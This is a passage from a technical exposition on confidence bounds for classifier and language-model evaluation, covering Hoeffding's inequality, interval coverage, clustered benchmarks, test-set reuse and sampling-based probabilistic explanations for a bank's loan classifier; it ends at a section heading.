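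Thulin also gives a way to plan the sample size. The average width of the exact 95% interval is close to

3.92 × √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n.

Setting this to 0.02, the width of an interval of ±0.01, gives 9,704 examples at p = 0.5. That is 100 more than the normal approximation gives and 8,741 fewer than Hoeffding's formula gives. At p = 0.05 it gives 1,924. These sample sizes give an average width of 0.02, so a particular interval may be wider, and may extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other. If the bank guesses p badly, its interval will be wider than planned, but the 95% confidence still holds.

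A bank that has already counted its errors has little reason to report Hoeffding's interval. The inequality is still useful for planning when nothing is known about p, and for scores that give partial credit, because the binomial distribution does not apply to them.

### When the normal approximation falls short

The *coverage* of a method is the fraction of its intervals, over repeated sampling, that contain p. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but the normal interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate, often has less. If the classifier makes unusually few errors on the test set by chance, p̂, the center of the interval, is too low. The estimated variance is then also too low, which makes the interval too narrow.

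If the true error rate is 5% and the test set has 100 examples, the normal interval covers the true rate only 87.7% of the time. Most of the misses happen when the classifier makes two errors or fewer, which has a probability of 11.8% and makes the classifier look better than it is. With 1,000 examples, coverage rises to about 94%.

The Wilson interval avoids much of the problem by computing the variance from each candidate p instead of from p̂, so its two limits are the roots of a quadratic equation. For 100 examples and p = 5%, the Wilson interval has 96.6% coverage and the exact interval has 98.3%.

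This has become an active question because some language model benchmarks are very small. In 2024, Miller proposed that developers report standard errors with benchmark scores and compute 95% intervals from the normal approximation. Miller justifies the approximation with the central limit theorem, which applies when the number of questions is large, but one of Miller's example benchmarks has only 164 questions.

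Bowyer and colleagues tested the approximation by drawing true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulating 200 data sets for each rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all success rates, and coverage was much worse near 0 and 1, where weak and strong models score. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and others shrank to a single point because the model got every question right or every question wrong.

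Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions, but they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. No such size exists because, as the 5% example suggests, the quality of the approximation depends on the expected number of errors (or of correct answers, if those are rarer), which was 5 in the smaller test set and 50 in the larger. For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact interval too wide. With 1,000 examples, however, the exact interval is less than a tenth of a percentage point wider than Wilson's, and its coverage is guaranteed.

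### Two recent uses on language models

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) applies the one-sided inequality to a language model that recommends steps for recovering from a cyberattack. A step counts as hallucinated if it brings recovery no closer. The estimate of h, the chance of such a step, is the fraction of hallucinated steps among n sampled from the model. The chance that h exceeds this estimate by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²).

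Their system then generates several candidate steps (three in the experiments) and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery time. All three are hallucinated with probability h³, and in that case the choice can't help. If 60 of 600 sampled steps are hallucinated, h is below 0.15 at 95% confidence, so h³ is below 0.0034.

The second step of this calculation assumes that the three candidates are independent draws with the same h, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't establish. Some incidents are probably harder than others. If the model hallucinated every step on a tenth of incidents and none on the rest, a sample across many incidents would put h near 0.1 and h³ near 0.001, but all three candidates would be hallucinated in one incident out of ten. Using h³ is justified only if the samples come from the incident at hand, where they are hardest to check. Hammar and colleagues acknowledge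 that calculating the recovery time requires knowledge of the attacker's behavior.

Li (2026) uses the two-sided formula in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* to plan a comparison of a language model's preferences with those of humans or another reference. Each draw is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one of which the reference prefers. The pair scores 1 if the model assigns the preferred answer a higher length-averaged probability than the other answer. Estimating the mean score to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 pairs, and estimating it to within 0.02 takes 4,612.

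Li tested eight models on 5,120 pairs and found agreement rates from 61% to 77%. Hoeffding's inequality gave an error of 0.0190 for every model. The *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed pairs many times and measures how much the average varies, gave errors of 0.0116 to 0.0134. Getting errors that small from Hoeffding's inequality would take two to almost three times as many pairs.

Li also lists problems the bound does not cover, including mislabeled pairs, test data that leaked into training, repeated use of the same benchmark, and pairs that don't represent the intended use. These can cause larger errors than the choice between Hoeffding and the bootstrap.

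### Choosing among several classifiers

Suppose the bank trains 20 classifiers, tests them all on the same 1,000 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. If each has a true error rate of 5% and they err independently, the selected classifier's test error will be around 3.7%, because the bank has picked the luckiest result. Classifiers often err on the same examples, which reduces the effect but rarely removes it.

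The union bound handles this if the bank fixes the list of classifiers before anyone looks at the test results. Each of the k classifiers gets an allowed chance of a miss of δ/k, so the formula becomes

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k estimates are then within ε of their true values, including the winner's. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Classifiers k | Test examples n |
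|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 |
| 20 | 33,424 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 |

At 95% confidence, comparing a million classifiers takes fewer than five times as many examples as testing one, because the required number of examples grows logarithmically with the number of classifiers. One test set is enough for all of them, because the union bound holds even when the accuracy estimates are dependent.

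But engineers usually look at the first result before they design the second classifier. The second classifier then depends on the test set, so the list is no longer fixed. The union bound can still cover this case if the engineers learn very little each time. Suppose they follow a fixed rule for designing classifiers and submit ten in turn, learning after each one only whether its test error is below 5%. There is one possible first classifier, two possible second classifiers, four possible third classifiers, and so on, for a total of 1,023. The rule determines all of them before the bank draws the test set, so the union bound applies with k = 1,023 and gives n = 53,097. With a hundred submissions, the number of possible classifiers is about 2¹⁰⁰, and n rises to about 365,000.

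Exact scores reveal much more. Dive into Deep Learning has an exercise on how many submissions it takes to extract all the labels of a test set from the scores alone. For 1,000 yes/no examples, 1,000 submissions are enough. The first labels every example "no", and its score gives the total number of errors. Each of the next 999 changes a single label to "yes", and the change in the score shows whether that label is correct. The last label then follows from the total. The next submission can have zero test error and still be useless on new cases.

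Few engineers do this on purpose, and the chapter suggests that the theoretical worst cases may be too pessimistic for ordinary work. It advises using a test set as rarely as possible and keeping several, so that after each round the old one can be used for tuning and a fresh one for the final measurement. The simple formula with k = 1 applies only with a fresh test set.

### Related questions and repeated answers

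Many test sets contain groups of related examples, such as several questions about one passage or near-duplicates of one problem. A model that gets one example in a group right will probably get the others right too, so each additional example from the group adds less information than an independent one would.

The loss is easy to calculate if every group, or *cluster*, has m examples and the scores of any two examples in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n scores is the sum of their n variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Each score has m − 1 companions in its cluster, and each companion adds ρ times the variance σ² of a single score. The variance of the average is therefore

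(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The second factor is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would give the same variance. This equals n when ρ = 0 and the number of clusters when ρ = 1, so in the latter case 738 copies of one applicant count as a single draw.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school math questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small language model attempted every problem 64 times. Each evaluation used 16 of those attempts and scored each problem by the fraction that were correct. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from. The effective sizes below follow from that ρ, and the last column shows how often an ordinary 95%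 interval, which ignores the clusters, contained the score on the whole pool.

| Templates × variants | Effective sample size | Standard deviation in points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 57 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 25 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 13 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary interval stays about 13.5 points wide throughout, even though the standard deviation more than triples. Coverage in the first row exceeds 95% because drawing problems without replacement from a limited pool reduces the variation.

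Hoeffding's bound with n = 100 fails for ten templates, even though it is loose. It gives an error of 13.6 points, which is only about 1.5 standard deviations here, so the score would miss by more than this roughly 14% of the time instead of at most 5%. A valid guarantee has to treat each template's average score as one draw. These averages lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies with n = 10, but the error is then 43 points. The effective size of 13 describes only the variance, so putting it into Hoeffding's formula would not give a guarantee.

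The effect of clustering varies a lot between benchmarks. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for clustering, using results from Anthropic's models. For a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. For 250 math questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so the 2,500 items were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

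Miller's correction estimates the dependence from the test results, by multiplying the deviations of scores in the same cluster. It needs a good number of clusters. In simulations with few questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage was still too low. Qiu found a similar problem with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On a programming benchmark, the bootstrap's coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two software repositories, and zero with a single repository, because there was nothing to resample. Estimating ρ from earlier models' results on the same benchmark and widening the ordinary interval accordingly restored coverage to 94% or 95%.

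Several answers to the same question also form a cluster. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. In Miller's calculation, differences between questions contribute a variance of 1/12, and the randomness of a single answer contributes 1/6. Ten answers per question reduce the second part to 1/60, so the variance of the average is (1/12 + 1/60)/100, or 0.001. A thousand independent draws would have a variance of 0.00025. The 1,000 answers therefore estimate accuracy only as precisely as 250 independent draws, and even an unlimited number of answers to the same 100 questions would only match 300.

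This assumes that the 100 questions represent a larger population of questions. To estimate only the model's average success on those 100, we can treat the answers as independent draws with different probabilities, which Hoeffding's first theorem allows. The formula then applies with n = 1,000 and gives an error of 4.3 points. The error can be much larger when we use the same data to estimate the skill that the questions are meant to measure.

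### A test set that differs from deployment

All these intervals describe the error rate on cases from the same source as the test set. Suppose the bank's classifier errs on 2% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If a tenth of the test set is self-employed, the error rate on the test set is 3.8%. If the bank then opens a branch where half the applicants are self-employed, the error rate at that branch is 11%.

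If the bank knows the new mix of the two groups, it can estimate the error rate in each group separately and weight the results by the group's share. By the union bound, 21,911 examples per group are enough to estimate both rates to within 0.01 at 95% confidence overall. The weights are easy to get wrong. In Qiu's programming benchmark, repositories contain very different numbers of tasks, and choosing them with equal probability put the average score 3 to 4 points below the score on the full set. Adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks removed most of the difference.

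Weighting can't help with cases that are missing entirely. The bank knows whether an applicant repaid only if it made the loan, so its test set contains nobody it turned down. The classifier will also be applied to such people, and its error rate on them could be anything. To measure it, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays.

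## Checking that part of an input is enough to explain a prediction

Random draws can estimate how often three of a loan applicant's 53 answers lead to rejection, but the bank first has to find those three. There are 23,426 ways to choose three answers out of 53, and 2⁵³ subsets of any size, which is too many for the bank to test. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses Hoeffding's formula in a search that tests only one subset per answer.

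### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that, when fixed at their values in the input, guarantees the same prediction whatever values the other features take. The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but few people could take in an explanation with 53 features. Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest that more than nine are probably too many for a human reader, citing a 1956 paper on memory by the psychologist George Miller.

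Many sufficient reasons are longer than that because they have to hold for every *completion*, every way of filling in the free features, however unlikely. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of image classifiers, where changing a small patch of a picture can often change the output. A sufficient reason therefore has to cover a large part of the picture, whatever the size of the object in it.

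An explanation can be much shorter if it allows a few exceptions. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. It outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of the features is at least 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1. For an input of all ones, the smallest sufficient reason has 251 features, the first and any 250 others. If we fix only the first feature and set the other 999 by fair coin flips, the model still outputs "yes" unless fewer than 250 of them are 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below 10⁻⁵⁴.

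A *probabilistic sufficient reason* is a set of features whose precision is at least a threshold T. When T = 1, it is an ordinary sufficient reason. Several papers write δ for the threshold and call the set a δ-relevant set or a δ-sufficient reason. Fixing every feature gives a precision of 1, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* points out, so the difficulty is reaching T with few features.

### Why the exact precision is hard to compute

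Wäldchen and colleagues show that, for classifiers in general, even checking one given set against T is hard for the complexity class PP. This class includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula. A single assignment can change the answer, so an approximate count may not be enough to determine it. Finding a small set also requires searching over subsets, and they prove that this combined problem is complete for a harder class, NP^PP.

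Sampling can replace the counting if every set has a precision of either at least T or less than T − γ. We can then estimate a set's precision from random draws and compare it with the midpoint, T − γ/2. Wäldchen and colleagues use 2 ln(3)/γ² draws, which makes the chance of a wrong answer at most one in three. This is Hoeffding's one-sided formula with ε = γ/2 and δ = 1/3. For γ = 0.04 it gives 1,374 draws, and lowering the maximum chance of error to 5% takes 3,745.

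The search remains hard even with such a gap. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed positive number. Returning all d features already gives a set within a factor of d, so the result rules out almost every useful guarantee about size.

Counting is easy for some classifiers. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the results determine a path to a prediction. Every input follows exactly one path, so *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) computes the precision by counting the completions that follow each path. This doesn't work for a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, because each input follows a separate path in every tree, so Izza and colleagues use sampling for forests.

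### The deletion algorithm

Izza and colleagues give up on finding the smallest set. Their algorithm starts with all m features fixed and gives each feature one turn:

1. Free the feature and keep the rest of the current set fixed.
2. Draw n random completions, run the classifier on them, and estimate the precision as the share that get the original prediction.
3. If the estimate is at least T, leave the feature out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

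After m turns, the features that remain are the explanation.

Each turn checks an estimate that could be off by more than ε. To keep the chance of any such error at or below δ, the algorithm allows each of the m checks an error probability of at most δ/m, and by the union bound these add up to at most δ. With m = 34 features, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, a single check on its own would take 4,612 draws. Dividing δ by 34 lowers it to about 0.0015 and nearly doubles the draws per check to 9,020, so the whole run takes 34 × 9,020, or 306,680, classifications.

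Using fresh draws for each check lets us apply the union bound even though the set being checked depends on the results of earlier checks. Whatever those results were, the estimate of the set's precision from the new draws is off by more than ε with probability at most δ/34.

Reusing one batch of random completions for every check would raise the same problem as reusing a test set. A run could test any of 2³⁴ − 1 sets, and the batch would need 34,070 completions to cover them all. Fresh draws are simpler and take less computation, because each check fixes different features and the classifier would still have to process the whole reused batch every time.

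Izza and colleagues reduce the sampling further by starting from a sufficient reason, which a logic solver can find. Its precision is exactly 1, so they can drop the features outside it without sampling. If it has 22 of the 34 features, they need only 22 checks of 8,475 draws each, which reduces the total by about 35%. They also use sampling to order the checks, starting with the features that seem to matter least.

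### When the precision equals the threshold

Izza and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a small decision tree on three features, which have four, five and four possible values. For one input, the precisions are:

| Fixed features | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 9/16 = 0.5625 |
| 3 | 14/20 = 0.7 |

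Suppose T = 0.7 and an algorithm tries to free the features in the order 1, 2, 3. Freeing feature 1 leaves {2, 3}, which passes with precision 0.75. Freeing feature 2 leaves {3}, whose precision is exactly 0.7. If the algorithm counts exactly, it accepts this set and returns {3}, the smallest possible explanation.

A sampling algorithm accepts {3} in only about half of its runs, because its estimate is about as likely to fall just below 0.7 as just above. In the other half, it puts feature 2 back and returns {2, 3}. More draws bring the estimates closer to 0.7 but leave them split evenly around it, so the algorithm accepts {3} no more reliably with a million draws than with a thousand.

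The other sets are easy to classify because their precisions are at least 0.05 away from the threshold. For three checks with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 5,985 draws per check, which makes the chance of a wrong decision about any one of these sets less than one in a trillion. If we move the threshold slightly, to T = 0.69, about 15,000 draws are enough to accept {3} at least 95% of the time.

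Choosing T to avoid such ties requires knowing the precisions in advance. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues make ties unlikely by drawing the threshold at random from a narrow range around T. One can also accept the uncertainty, since a precision of 0.69 or one unneeded feature would do the applicant little harm.

### What the output guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in the run is within ε of the true precision. The final set passed the last successful check, so its estimate was at least T and its precision is at least T − ε. If no check succeeded, the algorithm returns the set it started with, whose precision is 1. In the example with 34 features and T = 0.95, the output has precision of at least 0.93 with 95% confidence.

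This guarantee needs only one direction of Hoeffding's inequality, because a set with too low a precision is accepted only if its precision is overestimated. The one-sided formula reduces the draws per check from 9,020 to 8,153. A bank that has promised 95% precision may not want to deliver 93%, and Subercaseaux and colleagues mention that this could lead to legal issues. The bank can instead require an estimate of at least T + ε, which guarantees a precision of at least T but may keep more features.

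The bank could also use fewer draws in the search and then test the final set once with fresh draws. That test takes only 4,612 draws and needs no union bound, however the search was done. If the set fails, though, the bank has to search again, and repeated tests need their own union bound.

### Whether the output is minimal

The guarantee so far doesn't limit an explanation's length. An explanation is *subset-minimal* if no smaller set inside it reaches precision T. It is *locally minimal* if removing any single feature takes the precision below T. For ordinary sufficient reasons, where T = 1, the two properties are equivalent. If three answers force a rejection, adding a fourth can't undo it, so a feature the algorithm couldn't remove early on can't become removable later.

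When T is below 1, fixing another feature can lower the precision. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, a classifier labels a picture of a cat and a dog as "cat". Fixing the pixels that show the cat makes that label more likely, and then fixing those that show the dog makes it less likely.

Because of this, a single pass may miss a feature that could go. Suppose that a lender approves anyone who has a steady income and either no debt or a guarantor. An applicant with a steady income, debt and a guarantor gets the loan, and we look for an explanation with T = 0.7:

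- Freeing the guarantor leaves income and debt fixed. Half the completions lead to approval, so the guarantor goes back.
- Freeing the debt leaves income and guarantor, which always lead to approval, so the debt stays out.
- Freeing the income leaves only the guarantor. Half the completions lead to approval, so the income goes back.

The algorithm returns income and guarantor. But income alone has a precision of 0.75, since the only applicants with an income who fail are those with debt and no guarantor. The guarantor mattered only while the debt was fixed, but the algorithm checked the guarantor before freeing the debt and did not check it again. The output is therefore not even locally minimal, although every precision in the example is exact.

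The remedy is to start a new pass after each removal and stop when a full pass removes nothing. With 34 features, this takes at most 34 + 33 + … + 1, or 595, checks. The union bound then requires 12,597 draws per check instead of 9,020, but the additional checks add more computation than the additional draws per check. The final pass tries removing each remaining feature and rejects every removal. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output is therefore locally minimal up to the estimation error, meaning that its precision is at least T − ε and removing any one feature takes the precision below T + ε.

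An explanation can be far longer than necessary even when it is exactly locally minimal. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes a tree on three yes/no features that outputs "no" only when exactly two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), it outputs "yes". Freeing any one feature gives a precision of 1/2, because the freed feature can become 0 and leave two ones. Freeing all three gives 5/8, since five of the eight inputs get a "yes". With T = 5/8, no single feature can be removed, so the algorithm returns all three, even though the empty set would be enough.

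Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm always finds a subset-minimal explanation when T is below 1, even for decision trees. An explanation's precision on a tree is easy to compute by counting, so the hardness comes entirely from searching for the explanation.

Such cases seem to be rare in practice. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* ran the deletion algorithm with exact precisions on decision trees and checked the results with a solver. At thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, between 96.4% and 100% of the explanations were subset-minimal, depending on the data set. These experiments don't show how often estimation error breaks minimality, which Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) list as an open problem in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

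Bassan and colleagues also prove that this difficulty does not arise for *global* explanations, which average the precision over all inputs instead of explaining one. Suppose that, for some fixed values, a share q of the completions get a "yes". A random input with those values and a random completion of it agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Fixing another feature splits the completions into groups, each with its own share of "yes" results. Since the curve q² + (1 − q)² bends upward, the average precision over the groups can't be lower than the precision before the split. In the three-feature tree, the average precision rises from 0.53 with nothing fixed to 0.56, 0.63 and 1 with one, two and three features fixed. A greedy deletion algorithm with exact precisions therefore always ends with a subset-minimal global explanation. However, a global explanation identifies the features that matter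 to the classifier overall, while the rejected applicant wants to know about one decision.

### Results on forests and trees

Izza and colleagues tested the sampling version on random forests for 17 data sets, with T = 0.95. The explanations became shorter on average for all 17, though by very different amounts. The table gives the average number of features in the sufficient reason and in the explanation left after deletion:

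| Data set | All features | Sufficient reason | After deletion | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| german | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| soybean | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.97 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 |

The second row comes from data on German loan applicants, so a bank could replace a 12-part explanation with a three-part one. Explanations for the parity data can hardly be shortened, because the class depends on whether an odd number of certain features are 1, and freeing even one of those features makes the two classes equally likely. Average run times ranged from 0.13 to 6.59 seconds per explanation.

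Izza and colleagues also ran the algorithm from a larger starting set, made up of every feature that appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason. The final explanations were about the same length for most data sets, but for twonorm they averaged 8.1 features from the larger start and 4.4 from the smaller one. Both versions had to reach the same threshold, so many of the longer explanations must have been well above the minimum size.

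For decision trees, a solver can find the true minimum, and the sampled explanations came very close to it. With T = 0.9, the average lengths on eight data sets differed by at most 0.2 features. On a data set called texture, the sampled explanations were even shorter than the minimum ones, at 5.3 features against 5.4. That is possible because the averages cover different inputs. The figures for the exact minimum match those in the 2022 paper, which used at most 500 inputs per data set, whereas Izza and colleagues explained 4,378 inputs for texture. Sampling was also faster on all eight data sets, taking 0.25 seconds instead of 16.35 on the largest, but the two sets of times come from different computers. (The text of the paper says that the exact method was faster, which its own table contradicts.)

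### Counting completions instead of sampling them

For higher thresholds, Izza and colleagues replace sampling with *approximate model counting*. They write the classifier as a logical formula and use the program ApproxMC, or a variant of it, to estimate how many completions give the original prediction. The program adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining completions that give this prediction, until few enough are left to list. It then counts those and doubles the count once for each constraint. Dividing the result by the total number of completions gives the precision.

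This method bounds the relative error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between p/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)p. Izza and colleagues call this a stronger bound than Hoeffding's, which is true for a given ε because p is at most 1. But the difference is tiny when p is close to 1. For a precision of 0.99, a relative error of 1% is 0.0099, compared with an additive error of 0.01.

A relative error would be more useful if applied to the share of completions that change the prediction. If that share is 1%, a relative error of 10% gives the precision to within about 0.001. At 95% confidence, this requires 1.84 million draws by Hoeffding's formula and about 38,000 by the normal approximation.

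Izza and colleagues used the counter on seven binarized neural networks, in which weights and activations take only the values −1 and 1. Each network distinguished two handwritten digits, such as 0 and 8, from black-and-white pixels. With T = 0.99, the average explanation had 9 to 13 pixels, depending on the network, down from 19 to 30. Each explanation took an average of 28 seconds for the fastest network and 345 for the slowest, for which 11 of 100 attempts ran out of time. Finding the original sufficient reasons had taken about half a second each. They report that counting and sampling gave similar results in preliminary tests for thresholds up to 0.97, so the extra time for counting brings little benefit below that level.

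### Thousands of decisions from the same draws

The union bound remains practical with far more than 34 decisions. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study *circuits*, small parts of a neural network that produce a particular behavior, such as recognizing a crocodile. A circuit search runs the network on example images and keeps the components that seem to matter, but swapping a few examples can change which components it keeps. Anani and colleagues therefore repeat the search many times, leaving out each example with probability 0.6 in the image experiments. They keep a component only if they can show that the search would select it in more than, say, 90% of such runs.

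For the image network ResNet-101, this means making a decision on each of 3,840 components. A draw is one run of the search, and it scores 1 for a component if the search selects it. If a component's true chance of selection were only 0.9, all n runs would select it with probability 0.9ⁿ. Bringing that probability below 0.001 takes 66 runs. Covering all 3,840 components with a union bound means bringing it below 0.001/3,840, which takes 144 runs. This is near the top of the range reported by Anani and colleagues, 53 to 154 runs for thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9. They likewise estimate that the union bound roughly doubles the number of runs.

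These numbers come from the exact binomial distribution and assume that the runs agree perfectly. Hoeffding's one-sided formula gives 346 runs for one component and 759 for all of them, an increase by the same factor. The factor is this small partly because the allowed chance of error is already strict for a single component. With the two-sided formula, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, going from one decision to 3,840 more than triples the number of draws, from 4,612 to 14,928.

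A single run of the search scores every component, so all the decisions can share the same runs. The deletion algorithm, by contrast, needs new classifications for each check. Anani and colleagues use 1,000 runs, and storing intermediate results keeps the total time to about 2.4 times that of one search.

With the settings they use for images, including a stricter threshold of 0.95, they guarantee that adding, removing or replacing one example can't reverse the decision about any certified component. They don't guarantee that the circuit is enough to produce the prediction, which they measured separately. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits recognized the right class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the usual method, and had about half as many components. That test used the same photographs as the search, but the certified circuits also did better on several collections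 of unfamiliar images.

### Which completions to draw

Izza and colleagues fill in the free features uniformly at random. In the digit experiments, a completion therefore keeps about ten pixels of the original image and sets each of the others by a coin flip, so it looks like static. A 99% explanation describes how the network classifies these images, which it would not be used on in practice.

The precision can depend heavily on how the completions are drawn. Suppose that the bank's classifier approves exactly those applicants who own a home, and that 98% of applicants with a mortgage own one. An approved applicant asks whether having a mortgage explains the decision. The precision is 0.5 if the bank fills in the other answers with coin flips, since home ownership then appears in half of the completions, but 0.98 if it draws from real applicants with a mortgage. Taking more draws would not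 narrow this gap.

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) argues for drawing completions from the data distribution. Random completions may be improbable or even impossible, such as a person with a mortgage and no property. A classifier has learned nothing about such inputs, and its behavior on them may matter little.

Wäldchen and colleagues defend uniform completions with the example of a faulty boat detector that responds to water. If all realistic images show boats on water, then every realistic completion of the boat's pixels contains water, and the boat seems to explain the prediction. Uniform completions vary the water independently of the boat, which reveals that the detector depends on the water. Similarly, the classifier in the mortgage example doesn't use the mortgage, and only filling in the other features by coin flips reveals this.

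An applicant who wants to know whether the bank treats similar people alike needs the precision of 0.98 from one distribution, while an engineer who wants to know which answers the classifier uses needs the 0.5 from the other. If an explanation gives a precision without naming the distribution, readers can't tell which of these it measures.

Realistic completions are also hard to get, especially for the deletion algorithm. Its first check fixes 52 of the applicant's 53 answers, and probably nobody else in the bank's files gave the same 52. Even 20 yes/no answers allow more than a million combinations, so a bank with 100,000 files will often find no match.

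Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a probability model to the data and calculating from it. Because the exact precision is hard to compute even for very simple models, they instead calculate the classifier's average score, which gives a lower bound on the precision. For example, suppose a classifier approves applicants who score at least 0.5, no score exceeds 1, and the average score over the completions is 0.9. If a share p of the completions lead to approval, the average is less than p + 0.5(1 − p), so p must be more than 0.8. This calculation has no sampling error, but the bound holds only for the fitted model, and real applicants may differ from it.

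## Finding the smallest explanation of a linear classifier

The deletion algorithm can return an explanation far longer than necessary, and for classifiers in general no fast algorithm guarantees much better. For linear classifiers, however, Subercaseaux and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a smallest explanation for a threshold close to the one requested. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* describes this as the main positive result to date. The algorithm uses Hoeffding's formula at every step, and its estimates must be far more accurate than the tolerance promised to the user.

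A linear classifier outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its features reaches a cutoff. Here, each feature is 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and each free feature takes each value with probability 1/2.

### Precision and the knapsack problem

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that the exact precision is hard to compute. The proof relates it to the knapsack problem of counting how many selections from a list of items fit into a bag of limited capacity. If the items weigh 3, 5 and 6 kilograms and the bag holds 8 kilograms, five of the eight possible selections fit: no items, each item alone, and the 3 and 5 kilogram items together.

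Now take a linear classifier with weights 3, 5 and 6 and a cutoff of 9. It outputs "no" for exactly the five selections that fit. If we explain a "yes" without fixing any features, the precision is therefore 3/8, and anyone who can compute it can work out the number of selections that fit. Counting them is #P-complete, which makes computing the exact precision #P-hard. (The appendix of Subercaseaux and colleagues equates the count with the share of "yes" outputs, which would be 5/8 here. The slip doesn't affect the hardness.)

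This argument applies only to the exact precision. Estimating it to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes just 18,445 draws, whatever the weights are.

### Sorting the features by score

500 features have 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets, so we can't choose which features to keep by checking the precision of every subset. For a linear classifier, Subercaseaux and colleagues give each feature a *score* with the same absolute value as the feature's weight. The score is positive if the feature's value in the input pushes the sum toward the actual output, and negative if it pushes the other way.

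Their example has five features with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a cutoff of 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a sum of 6, so the output is "yes". The third feature has a negative weight but is absent, which helps, so its score is 3. Fixing the features in order of score gives:

| Features fixed | Score of the last one | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 7/8 |
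| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | −1 | 1 |
| all | −1 | 1 |

No other pair does as well as features 1 and 3. The next best, 1 and 4, has a precision of 5/8.

Swapping two features shows why it is always best to fix the features with the highest scores. Features 1 and 4 both have the value 1, with weights 5 and 2. If we fix feature 1 and free feature 4, together they contribute 7 or 5 to the sum, each half the time. If we fix feature 4 and free feature 1, they contribute 7 or 2. Fixing feature 1 is therefore at least as good, whatever values the other features take. By repeating such swaps, we can turn any set of k features into the k with the highest scores without lowering the precision.

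Fixing a feature with a negative score can lower the precision. For example, adding feature 2 to feature 1 lowers it from 1/2 to 3/8. But by the time we reach the negative scores in the sorted list, the precision is already 1, because the features still free all have their least helpful values in the input, and the input still gets a "yes".

Since the precision never falls as we go down the list, a binary search can find where it first reaches the threshold T. With T = 0.8, the search first tests the top two features, 1 and 3, which pass with a precision of 7/8. It then tests the top feature alone, which fails at 1/2, so it returns features 1 and 3. For the bank's 53 answers, the search takes at most six checks, compared with 53 for one pass of the deletion algorithm.

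When T = 1, the search needs no sampling, because we can set each free feature to its least helpful value and see whether the output changes. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses the same greedy choice for linear classifiers with a reject option.

### Drawing the threshold at random

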